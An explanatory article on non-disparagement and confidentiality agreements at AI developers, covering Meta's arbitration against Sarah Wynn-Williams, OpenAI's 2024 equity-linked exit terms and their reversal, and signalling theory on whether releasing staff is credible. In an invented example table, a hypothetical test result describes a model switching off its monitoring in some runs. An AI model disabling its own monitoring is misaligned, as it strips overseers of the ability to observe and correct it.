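# Releasing AI employees from non-disparagement agreements as a credibility signal

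## Non-disparagement clauses and the other limits on what AI staff can say

A non-disparagement clause is a promise in a contract not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. Employers in many industries include these clauses in agreements for departing staff. They became an issue in AI policy in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they signed one. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most of them from the promise. Whether such a release gives outsiders a reason to trust a company that trains the most capable AI models depends on what the company gives up, whether it can reverse the release, and how much more people can say as a result.

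Outsiders such as legislators, journalists and customers care about what AI staff can say because they see mostly what a developer chooses to publish. The developer's employees also see test results before a model comes out, records of incidents, and arguments over whether a product is ready. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, said in a London lecture in November 2026 that "the people who know are on the inside," according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report.

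When all former employees have signed non-disparagement clauses, outsiders also can't infer anything from their silence. If the employees were free to speak and none of them complained, that would be mild evidence that there was little to complain about.

### What each limit covers

People often confuse the non-disparagement clause with the confidentiality agreement, which is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information, whether flattering or damaging. The confidentiality agreement does not cover anything already public. News reports tend to call both "NDAs". For example, KQED, a Californian broadcaster, wrote of "the non-disparagement agreement or NDA".

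Even without a contract, a person or company can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. Truth is a complete defence to defamation, but usually not to a claim for breaching a non-disparagement clause.

A departing employee who signs a waiver of claims gives up the right to sue the company, for example over unfair dismissal. The waiver does not limit what the employee can say. Lawyers often call it a "release", but that word is better kept for when a company ends someone's non-disparagement duty. Such a release is stronger than a non-enforcement promise, in which the company leaves the clause in the contract and states that it will not use it.

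Finally, in nearly all of the United States, a company may dismiss an employee for any reason that the law does not forbid, and public criticism of the company can be reason enough. The company loses this power when the employee leaves, which is when the contract terms start to matter most.

An invented case shows how these limits overlap. Joan tests models at a developer called Calder and has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause. She is considering making four statements.

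| Joan's statement | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality agreement | Defamation law | Dismissal, while she works there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion: "Calder's leaders do not take safety seriously" | Covers it | Does not cover it | Rarely covers opinion | Possible |
| A criticism from public facts: "Calder promised a safety report with every model, and its latest came out without one" | Covers it | Does not cover it | Only if false | Possible |
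| An unpublished test result: "The model switched off its monitoring in 4 of 50 runs" | Covers it, since it reflects badly on Calder | Covers it | Only if false | Possible |
| A report to a regulator, with the test result, that Calder broke the law | May cover it as written, but the law can override the clause | May cover it as written, but the law can override the agreement | Only if false, and often not even then | The law may forbid it |

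A waiver of claims would not stop any of the four. The report to the regulator is different because statutes treat some reports as protected disclosures, based on their content and recipient, and protect the people who make them from retaliation.

Suppose Joan leaves and Calder releases her from the non-disparagement clause. She can now voice her opinion and use public facts to criticise Calder without facing a contract claim. She still cannot publish the test result, which is her most specific evidence, because the confidentiality agreement covers it separately. The release has some value even so, because an opinion from someone who has seen the results carries more weight than the same opinion from a stranger, and listeners may guess from Joan's tone what sort of results she saw.

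### Where the clauses appear and why companies want them

Non-disparagement clauses appear in several kinds of contract, and what the signer gets in return varies. In a hiring contract, a new employee accepts the clause in exchange for the job, before seeing anything to criticise. A company may instead put the clause in an exit agreement, which it asks a departing employee to sign and which usually includes a waiver of claims. In return, the company usually offers severance pay that it does not otherwise owe, often some weeks' or months' salary, and anyone who would rather keep the right to criticise can turn the money down. In a settlement, the payment is for ending the lawsuit and staying silent about the dispute. OpenAI's exit terms were unusual because they put at risk equity that staff had already earned.

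Some clauses bind only the employee, and mutual ones rarely bind both sides equally. In *Complaint*, the document that opened her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) quotes a mutual clause from her 2017 agreement with the company, then called Facebook. She promised to make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its officers and employees, its products, its finances or her own departure. The company promised to issue no internal or public statements or press releases of that sort about her. Under that wording, a critical remark to a friend would break her promise, while a similar remark about her by a Meta manager probably would not break the company's.

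Exit agreements often also require the signer to keep the agreement secret, usually because the company does not want the next person it dismisses to know how much it paid the last one. But the secrecy normally covers the whole document, so a former employee may be unable to explain why she will not comment. Outsiders then cannot count how many people are under a non-disparagement clause.

Companies have ordinary reasons to want these terms. A dismissed employee may not fully know why she was dismissed, and if she goes public, the company often cannot answer without exposing confidential details about her colleagues or giving her lawyers material for a claim. Even winning a lawsuit is expensive. By paying severance in exchange for these terms, the company ends both the legal and the reputational risk, and the employee gets money she had no right to. Law firms' standard severance templates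 routinely include non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Finding them in a developer's paperwork is therefore weak evidence that anyone there set out to hide a safety problem, since the developer may just have used the template unedited.

The business case for non-disparagement clauses leaves out the public. The company and the departing employee each gain something from a severance agreement, while the public loses information and has no say in the terms. That loss may be small when the company sells an ordinary product. It is larger, whatever the original motive for the clause, when the silenced employee knows something about a technology that could harm people who never dealt with the company.

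### Vested equity and tender offers

Technology companies pay much of their employees' compensation in equity, a share in the company's value that staff earn in stages. Equity is vested once an employee has earned it under the pay agreement, and unvested until then. Employees normally lose their unvested equity when they leave. Wynn-Williams alleges that her dismissal cost her 13,167 unvested share units, worth about $8 million at the 2026 price. Such a loss is harsh but normal, whereas a company that threatens vested equity is threatening to take back pay the employee has already earned.

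Most shares in a private company can't be sold on an open market. Holders generally wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of shares for cash, and the company largely decides when to hold one and who can take part. If Calder granted Joan 4,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years, and she left after three, she would own 3,000 shares, worth $600,000 on paper at $200 each. If Calder then shut her out of every tender offer, she would still own the shares but might have no practical way to sell them. So a private company can put pressure on a former employee either by threatening to cancel her vested equity or by letting her keep it and stopping her from selling it.

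### Enforcement: Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies seldom need to enforce non-disparagement clauses because most people who sign them keep quiet. Meta's case against Wynn-Williams is a public example of what can happen when someone speaks out. The case concerns her years in social media policy, not AI research, but Meta also develops AI and the clause is a common type.

According to her complaint, Meta dismissed her on 24 August 2017 and she signed a severance agreement on 7 September. Meta also told Fortune (2026) that she signed it "when she accepted a large severance payment years ago". Two news reports get the timing wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, puts the signature "during her onboarding", and KQED places it in her time as an employee. Unlike a new recruit, she already knew what she was promising to keep quiet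 about when she signed, and Meta was offering her money.

Wynn-Williams and Meta dispute how freely she signed. She alleges duress and says the company made her signature a condition of keeping her family's health cover and of claiming back more than $300,000 she had spent on its executives' travel and other business costs. Meta points to the payment she received, which Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts at $780,000. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can accept a large sum under heavy pressure.

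In March 2025 she was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta executives of sexual harassment and the company of helping the Chinese government with censorship. Meta's lawyers first wrote to her publisher, Macmillan, suggesting that the book might contain false statements, as they would in a defamation dispute. A day later they instead filed for arbitration under the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, which required disputes to go to this private process rather than to court. Meta did not have to prove any statement false under the clause, whereas truth would have been a complete defence in a defamation suit. By the time of her complaint in June 2026, Meta had brought no defamation claim, though it maintains that the book is "riddled with false claims".

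The emergency arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Wynn-Williams did not attend; she says Meta sent the notice to an old email address it knew she no longer used. Macmillan attended and argued that an agreement it had never signed could not bind it. The next day the arbitrator ruled for Meta against Wynn-Williams but found that he had no authority over the publisher. According to the Washington Times (2025), the order bars her from promoting the book and from disparaging Meta or its employees, whether or not she believes her comments are true. It also required her to stop the book's distribution as far as she is able and to retract earlier critical comments within her control.

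The arbitrator found that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*, and the order was to stand unless the full arbitration reversed it. Meta has since gone further than the ruling by stating that an arbitrator "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. The arbitrator did not examine the book's allegations, as Macmillan pointed out in a statement to Fortune (2025). Macmillan continued to sell the book, which became a number one bestseller.

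The order restricted the memoir's author, and its effects went well beyond the book. The fullest account is *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), which her lawyers wrote and which presents only her side. When the emergency arbitrator refused to lift the order in late March 2025, he suggested that she could not even hold informal discussions with legislators, since they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified before a US Senate subcommittee nine days later. In early 2026 she spoke at British events on internet regulation, AI and digital warfare, after telling the organisers that she could not discuss Meta or the memoir. Meta asked the arbitrator now in charge of the case to penalise her for those appearances at $1,500 a violation, on top of the $50,000 it seeks for each breach of the original clause.

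That arbitrator warned her that she would break the order if she chose to appear anywhere she should know the book would be on sale and her presence would be likely to encourage sales. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, he declined to say. She asked the organisers not to sell the book, and in May 2026 she sat on the panel without speaking. Meta sought further penalties, citing press reports that sales had risen. Her lawyers said that by then she could not commit to an invitation to speak about AI at the University of Michigan.

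In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on this statement when she decided to publish, and her motion describes it as a commitment not to enforce such clauses. But the words quoted in her complaint describe only what Meta asks of its personnel and do not mention agreements signed earlier. Her lawyers read the statement as covering her because it made no exception. Meta went on to enforce the clause. A former employee who treats a general policy statement as a personal release risks the same outcome.

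In June 2026 she sued in a federal court in California to have the order lifted and the severance agreement set aside. Meta says that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money, and that the lawsuit is a way to sell books. The full arbitration hearing was due in October, but in late November the interim order was still in force, more than twenty months after an emergency hearing she had not attended. "So many times I go to say something and just... stop," she wrote that month, in an essay quoted by Wilkins.

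## OpenAI's equity-linked exit agreements and their reversal in May 2024

Unlike Meta, which paid Wynn-Williams severance when she signed her non-disparagement clause, OpenAI offered departing staff nothing new for signing. Those who signed kept their vested equity, and OpenAI told staff they could lose it if they refused. Vox, the news site that broke the story, reported that staff at OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, often received most of their expected pay in equity. Refusing could therefore cost someone millions of dollars.

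### How OpenAI put vested equity at risk

The threat depended on several documents, so an employee who read only one could easily miss it. Staff held their equity as units in holding companies named Aestas, governed by OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Units normally vested over four years, a quarter on the first anniversary and the rest monthly. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general waiver of claims against the company. If she missed that deadline, all her units, including the vested ones, were reduced to zero, retroactive to the day she left.

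The same rule required the waiver to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what else it contained, and OpenAI included a non-disparagement clause.

The non-disparagement clause was in paragraph 14 of the exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned that year. The agreement was titled "General Release", meaning a waiver of claims, and under paragraph 1, employees who signed would keep their vested units. The covering letter repeated the 60-day rule and described the document only as "a release of claims agreement", so someone who relied on the letter would not have expected a ban on criticism.

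She also had much less than 60 days to find it, because the agreement became void unless she signed within seven days. If she missed that deadline, the 60-day limit on her units kept running and she depended on OpenAI to send her another copy. Vox described two former employees who asked for more time to read the papers or consult a lawyer. A company representative told one that the agreement needed a signature within seven days, and told the other that not signing could affect his or her equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Vox put the terms to four employment law specialists. One, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

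Most people signed. After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers that dropped the threat to cancel his units. OpenAI now warned that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which were in practice the only way to turn the units into cash. It could do this because the Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager choose who could sell in a tender offer, how much and at what price, and required the company's consent for any other transfer. OpenAI could therefore leave a former employee with units he could not sell and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

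The Aestas agreement gave the company two more powers over people who had left. It could buy back their units for cash at "fair market value" whenever it chose. It could also remove members and cancel their vested units on several grounds, including a good-faith finding that their continued membership would be materially adverse to the company's interests. Vox summarised this power as covering anyone the company dismissed, which is broader than the text. The company could still plausibly argue that a prominent critic met the "materially adverse" test.

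### What the signers promised

A departing employee who signed the agreement promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about the company's officers, directors, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no exception for true statements, and OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee.

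Paragraph 10 required her to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told anyone else. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that a former employee would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed.

If OpenAI proved that an employee had broken either promise, it could claim its legal fees, the equity she had kept by signing, and damages, which the contract did not cap. Her equity therefore remained at risk for as long as she held it.

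The agreement made exceptions for legal rights that a person cannot sign away, including the right to give information to government agencies. But the signer gave up any money that an agency might recover on their behalf. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law.

Some people signed without feeling threatened. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluator METR, wrote that it almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and lawyers later told her that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable. Her case suggests that the contracts silenced some signers less than their wording implies. But someone who read the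 agreement closely and still held most of her savings in OpenAI units had good reason to be careful.

OpenAI had used non-disparagement clauses in exit papers since at least 2017, when it was a non-profit with no equity to give. It added the threat to departing employees' equity in 2019, according to a message from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, leaked to Vox.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

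Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years in its governance and safety teams, where he worked mainly on forecasting. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI generally smarter than humans. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's paperwork and messages made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

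He did not mention the agreement when he announced his departure. On 11 May he disclosed his refusal in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, and added that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say.

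Kokotajlo believed he had given the money up, and Piper first reported it as a loss, but he kept it. Sixty days from his April resignation would have run out at the end of May at the earliest, and by then OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. His refusal was still a costly decision, because he had every reason to expect the loss when he made it.

Mowshowitz's claim, quoted by AIWI, that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused is probably too strong. Former employees Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger have reported that they were under no such agreement, either because they refused it or because OpenAI never offered it to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before his first units were due to vest, says he turned down equity worth close to $1 million that the company offered him for signing. His case is closer to ordinary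 severance, because he had not yet earned the equity. Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing with so much vested equity at stake and then saying so in public.

### From the first report to the memo, 17 to 23 May

On 17 May 2024 Vox published Piper's first report, which described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy and the threat to vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term AI safety, resigned that same week, and many people were asking why former staff said so little. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper in a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Piper later said that OpenAI had also contacted Kokotajlo within three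 hours of publication.

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said the company was already changing them. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that any former employee who was worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him, and that the company would fix that too.

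On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, this time with the documents. All three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, are Altman's. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the exit agreement for the company. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the covering letter with the 60-day rule.

The documents weaken Altman's claim of ignorance but do not disprove it. His signature on the Aestas agreement shows that he formally approved the power to cancel vested equity and could have known about it. However, the cancellation rule comes about fifty pages into the agreement, and chief executives sign long contracts they have not read. His signature is also no evidence that he knew about the non-disparagement clause, because the agreement mentions only a waiver of claims. The covering letter is harder for Kwon to explain.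 He signed it as general counsel, and it is short and states in one plain sentence that people must sign to keep their vested units. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress caused to former staff but did not answer the question.

That evening OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement, which it said it had shared with current employees the same day. In it, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it began writing to the former employees.

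### What the memo changed

The memo of 23 May dealt with equity first. OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. This covered people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo.

OpenAI's messages varied in how they treated the freedom to criticise. OpenAI told some recipients that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" in the exit agreement. (A non-solicitation provision restricts someone from recruiting a company's staff or approaching its customers.) It told others that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is only a promise not to enforce, though it covered the whole agreement rather than just two clauses. Barnes received a release from the two clauses in her exit agreement and a non-enforcement promise for similar clauses in other documents. Mowshowitz complained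 that OpenAI had never revoked the agreements and had stated only that it did not intend to enforce them, which was true of some messages but not all.

Barnes also doubted the legal status of her email, because under the exit agreement any amendment needed the signatures of both sides.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The main exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The company did not name the people who had them. The standard exit agreement bound only the employee, so a mutual clause would normally mean that someone had negotiated special terms, which senior people are best placed to do. Piper believed that Sutskever was in this group and that the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic, a rival developer, probably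 were too. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released, made a similar guess. If they were right, OpenAI released nearly all the rank-and-file employees who had left, but not several people who had seen its leadership up close. The exception is defensible, since OpenAI would otherwise have given up its own protection while still being barred from disparaging the other person, but it could have offered to end both promises together.

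OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its "standard" exit papers for people who left later. It did not rule out including one in individually negotiated agreements.

### Access to tender offers

The memo did not mention tender offers. A former employee who fully trusted it could still worry that, if she criticised OpenAI, she would keep her units but not be allowed to sell them. Vox had already asked OpenAI whether it used exclusion from sales as a threat. The company replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. This did not address people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

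In late May one former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether, and under what circumstances, it would exclude anyone from a tender offer. He had received no answer when CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) appeared on 11 June. CNBC had seen internal documents about OpenAI's three tender offers since 2021. Former employees typically sold months after current employees. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI excluded former employees who had joined competitors from the official offer, so they had to sell in separate transactions, to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

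To explain these rules, OpenAI said that the law required it to give every seller in an offer the same information, and that it did not want competitors' staff to see it. The information had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI said it had separated current from former staff to avoid delaying sales by current employees. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. The rules may have had ordinary commercial purposes, but they also gave OpenAI a way to punish critics, and it had threatened to exclude at least one person who would not sign.

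Former employees also worried about OpenAI's power to buy back their units. They told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to file a form with the US tax authority listing the units' fair market value as $0, and they asked OpenAI whether it could now buy the units back for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0. It also told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. The assurance about signing was new, but it was about price, while the complaints were about who could sell, when and how much.

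OpenAI settled most of this about a week later, in a document it shared with holders through its equity software. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported the terms on 24 June. The table compares them with the May memo.

| What OpenAI could do to a former employee | After the memo of 23 May | After the June policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel her vested units because she did not sign | OpenAI promises never to do it | Unchanged |
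| Buy back her units at "fair market value" | Not mentioned | OpenAI promises not to enforce the power and to rewrite the documents |
| Set her a lower sales limit than current staff | Not mentioned | The same limit applies to all sellers |
| Keep her out of the official offer because she works for a competitor | Not mentioned | She takes part like other former staff |
| Put current staff ahead of her when investors want fewer units than people wish to sell | Not mentioned | OpenAI keeps this power |
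| Keep her out because she refused to sign or criticised the company | Not mentioned | CNBC reported no specific promise |

Later sales were consistent with the policy. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that a new tender offer was going ahead under the looser rules, and that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could potentially sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares in total, according to Clark (2025). So OpenAI did open its sales to former staff as a group, and a critic could rely on a company policy and a record of the company following it. Vox had asked for a more specific commitment not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising OpenAI.

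The June document also left out "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested equity to charity and gain a tax benefit. OpenAI could still exclude former employees from these rounds.

### How many people did OpenAI release?

OpenAI did not publish how many people had signed the agreements or how many it had released from them. In late May 2024, a group of LessWrong users, including the researcher Adam Scholl, tried to find out from public information. They reported in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) that over 500 people might have signed and that only 5 had publicly reported being released.

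They started by listing everyone they could find who had left OpenAI, partly using data from AI Watch, a database of people who work on AI safety, and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. They assumed that most of these people had signed, because the financial pressure was so great. They then looked for public statements from anyone on the list and invited former employees who were free of the clause to comment or email so they could update the list.

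The title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for user data. If the company receives such an order, it removes the notice, and readers can infer why. The LessWrong users hoped for a similar effect among former employees. As more of them announced that they were free of non-disparagement agreements, silence from the rest would more strongly suggest that they were still bound.

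They were most concerned about people whose new jobs involved judging OpenAI. These included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Anyone in such a post who was secretly bound not to criticise OpenAI would have a serious conflict of interest, even if it never affected their work.

The two numbers don't show what share of its signers OpenAI released, though some readers have taken them to mean about 1%. The count would have been five if OpenAI had released all 500 and one in a hundred had announced it, or if it had released only five and all of them had announced it.

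The figure of 500 is also uncertain, because it counts former employees rather than those who signed. Several people on the original list, including Geoffrey Irving of the British institute, wrote in to say they had never signed. Others had left before any of their equity vested.

Released employees also had good reasons to say nothing. One noticed that OpenAI had released him from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the secrecy clause, so he could not say that the agreement existed. He asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention it and received it. He did not know whether others were holding back for the same reason, and thought he might have been unusually cautious. Hilton pointed out that most people don't want to criticise a former employer or attach their names to a controversy, and that some were still deciding what to say. The count was also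 taken only about a week after the memo. AIWI still gives the figure of five in a case study that covers events up to January 2026, but that figure comes from the LessWrong post.

Piper joined the discussion under the post and argued that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the memo told her that OpenAI had since released them, and many others confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of no one who signed after 2019 and did not receive the email. People who signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by asking. She also thought it would be foolish of OpenAI to announce a general release and then secretly withhold it from many people, since word would probably get out.

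This is better evidence than the count, because Piper had asked people directly and they could answer in confidence. But as the post pointed out, people who were still bound could not safely say so, and those most afraid of OpenAI might not have contacted a journalist even anonymously. The post still considered it possible that OpenAI had left out large numbers of people, but its greater concern was that OpenAI had not released many of those in key positions. On the evidence from both sides, OpenAI very likely released most ordinary signers, but whether it had released particular senior people remained unknown unless they disclosed it themselves.

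### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI said it had made a mistake and was correcting it. Kwon told employees that "the team" had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now" and that the terms did not reflect its values. OpenAI also stressed that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

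Critics thought OpenAI had acted because it was found out. On 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company staff published an open letter asking developers for wider freedoms. In a statement that day, he welcomed the promised changes but said OpenAI had used intimidation for a long time and "only course-corrected under public pressure". He was also troubled that leaders who had signed off on the policies said they had not known about them. In a message to colleagues that CNBC saw, an employee who resigned around the same time asked how Altman expected people to trust him with powerful AI when the company had failed at the much simpler task of treating departing employees fairly.

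Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's lawyers may well have started redrafting the exit papers in April, as Kwon's message implies. But new papers would have helped only people who had not yet left, and that spring the company was still pressing departing employees to sign within seven days.

The order of events also supports the critics' account. OpenAI promised not to cancel equity hours after Vox's first report. It announced the release of former employees on the day Vox published the documents, and it equalised access to tender offers about a week after CNBC reported on the unequal limits. The changes came one at a time, each soon after a news report. An internal clean-up would not explain that timing, though it might eventually have produced the same changes. The equity provision had been in place for about five years, and OpenAI withdrew the threat and began releasing people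 within six days of the provision becoming public.

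## When a concession is a credible signal

Outsiders could not easily tell from the timing of OpenAI's reversal whether it was a change of heart or an effort to end the bad press. Economists and political scientists have studied such problems since the 1950s, mostly in job markets and disputes between states. They describe a sender who knows something a receiver wants to know, but has a reason to mislead. Here the sender is a developer, and the receivers are the legislators, customers, recruits and journalists who want to know how seriously it takes safety. The reasoning is easier to follow with only two types of developer: careful ones, which act on their safety promises even when that is expensive, and careless ones, which do not.

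### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from such messages. The sender observes a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender reports only a range that contains the number.

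Suppose that Calder, the invented developer, knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and outsiders think every score equally likely. Outsiders want to respond to the true score, while Calder wants them to respond as if it were 10 points higher. If Calder announced exact scores, it would add 10 points each time, outsiders would learn to subtract them, and the figures would stop meaning anything. A vaguer message can survive. If Calder reports only whether the score is above or below 30, outsiders respond as if it were 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true score is 20, Calder would like a response suited to 30. The response to "below 30" comes closer to that, so Calder tells the truth. But if Calder wanted an extra 25 points or more, even this would break down, and outsiders would do best to ignore it. (The figures assume that each side's loss grows with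 the square of the error.)

OpenAI's statement in May 2024 that its equity terms did not reflect its values was cheap talk in this sense, because a careful and a careless company would both have made it. A statement is more credible when the speaker has a reputation to lose. Spence (1973) observed in *Job Market Signaling* that someone who expects to return to the same market many times may report accurately now to be credible later. Developers also make safety statements repeatedly, but outsiders can punish only the inaccuracies they discover, and staff are often best placed to reveal them.

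*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A developer comes close to verifiable disclosure if it publishes its standard exit agreement, since departing staff can check the text against their own copies. Outsiders may then wonder why a competitor keeps its agreement secret. But a careless developer could publish the same document, so readers would learn about the developer's contracts but little about its safety work.

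### Costly signals and the separating condition

Spence's answer was that an act can be informative if the wrong sort of sender would lose too much by copying it. His example was an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Half are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example does not make them more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, perhaps because the more productive group finds studying easier.

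The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises pay by 1. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and so does not reach it. A more productive applicant does, because it takes only 0.75. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect, and the employer can then infer an applicant's productivity from their education.

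Spence also described pooling, in which both groups act alike. Both groups find the threshold worth reaching if it is below 0.5 and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to everyone who reaches it and 1 to everyone else. The requirement then persists even though the employer learns nothing from it.

The same reasoning gives a condition under which a release distinguishes careful developers from careless ones:

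*expected cost to a careful developer < benefit of trust < expected cost to a careless developer*

A developer benefits from trust when outsiders believe it is careful. The harm it can expect from releasing employees comes mainly from criticism that the non-disparagement clauses would have prevented.

Releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements separates a careful developer from a careless one only when the benefit of being trusted falls between what the release would cost each of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each damaging criticism costs a developer $10 million in lost business and recruits. A careful developer expects two after a release, costing $20 million, and a careless one expects eight, costing $80 million. If trust is worth $50 million, only the careful developer releases its staff. If it is worth $10 million, neither does. If it is worth $200 million, both do,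 because even the partial trust that outsiders give when they cannot tell the two apart is worth more than $80 million. Spence made a similar point about education. When it comes only in large units, there may be no amount that one group will buy and the other will not.

A release can be credible without hurting a careful developer. A credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, but not necessarily an honest one, as Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), an article about signals between states. A release that badly hurts a developer is no more credible for that reason alone, since the harm may just mean that former staff had a lot to criticize.

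### Does a release meet the condition?

A release can be expensive even for a careful developer, whose former staff should have little to criticise, because people resent dismissals and missed promotions at well-run companies too. A developer that recruits people who worry about safety may also hear more complaints about safety than one that does not. If the careful developer in the example expected six damaging criticisms, a release would cost it $60 million and it would keep the clauses. Outsiders can discount some complaints, since a dispute over a bonus is not evidence about model testing, but a former employee with a grudge can present that dispute as a safety concern.

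Yoder describes a similar difficulty for peaceful states. Disarming may reassure a rival, but it also leaves the state more exposed to everyone else. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, so a state pretending to be peaceful only has to imitate weak ones.

A careless developer should have more to lose from a release because its former staff have more to expose. But they may choose not to criticize it. Some joined because they shared its priorities, some still hold equity that would lose value if their criticism hurt the company, and others want to keep working in a small industry. If the careless developer also expected only two damaging criticisms, it would have no more to lose from releasing its staff than the careful one.

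Evidence from ordinary employers supports the premise that worse employers lose more when their employees can speak freely. *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, examines reviews on Glassdoor, where staff rate their employers, after three US states barred companies from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary of the study, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6%, and most of the fall came at companies that already had low ratings.

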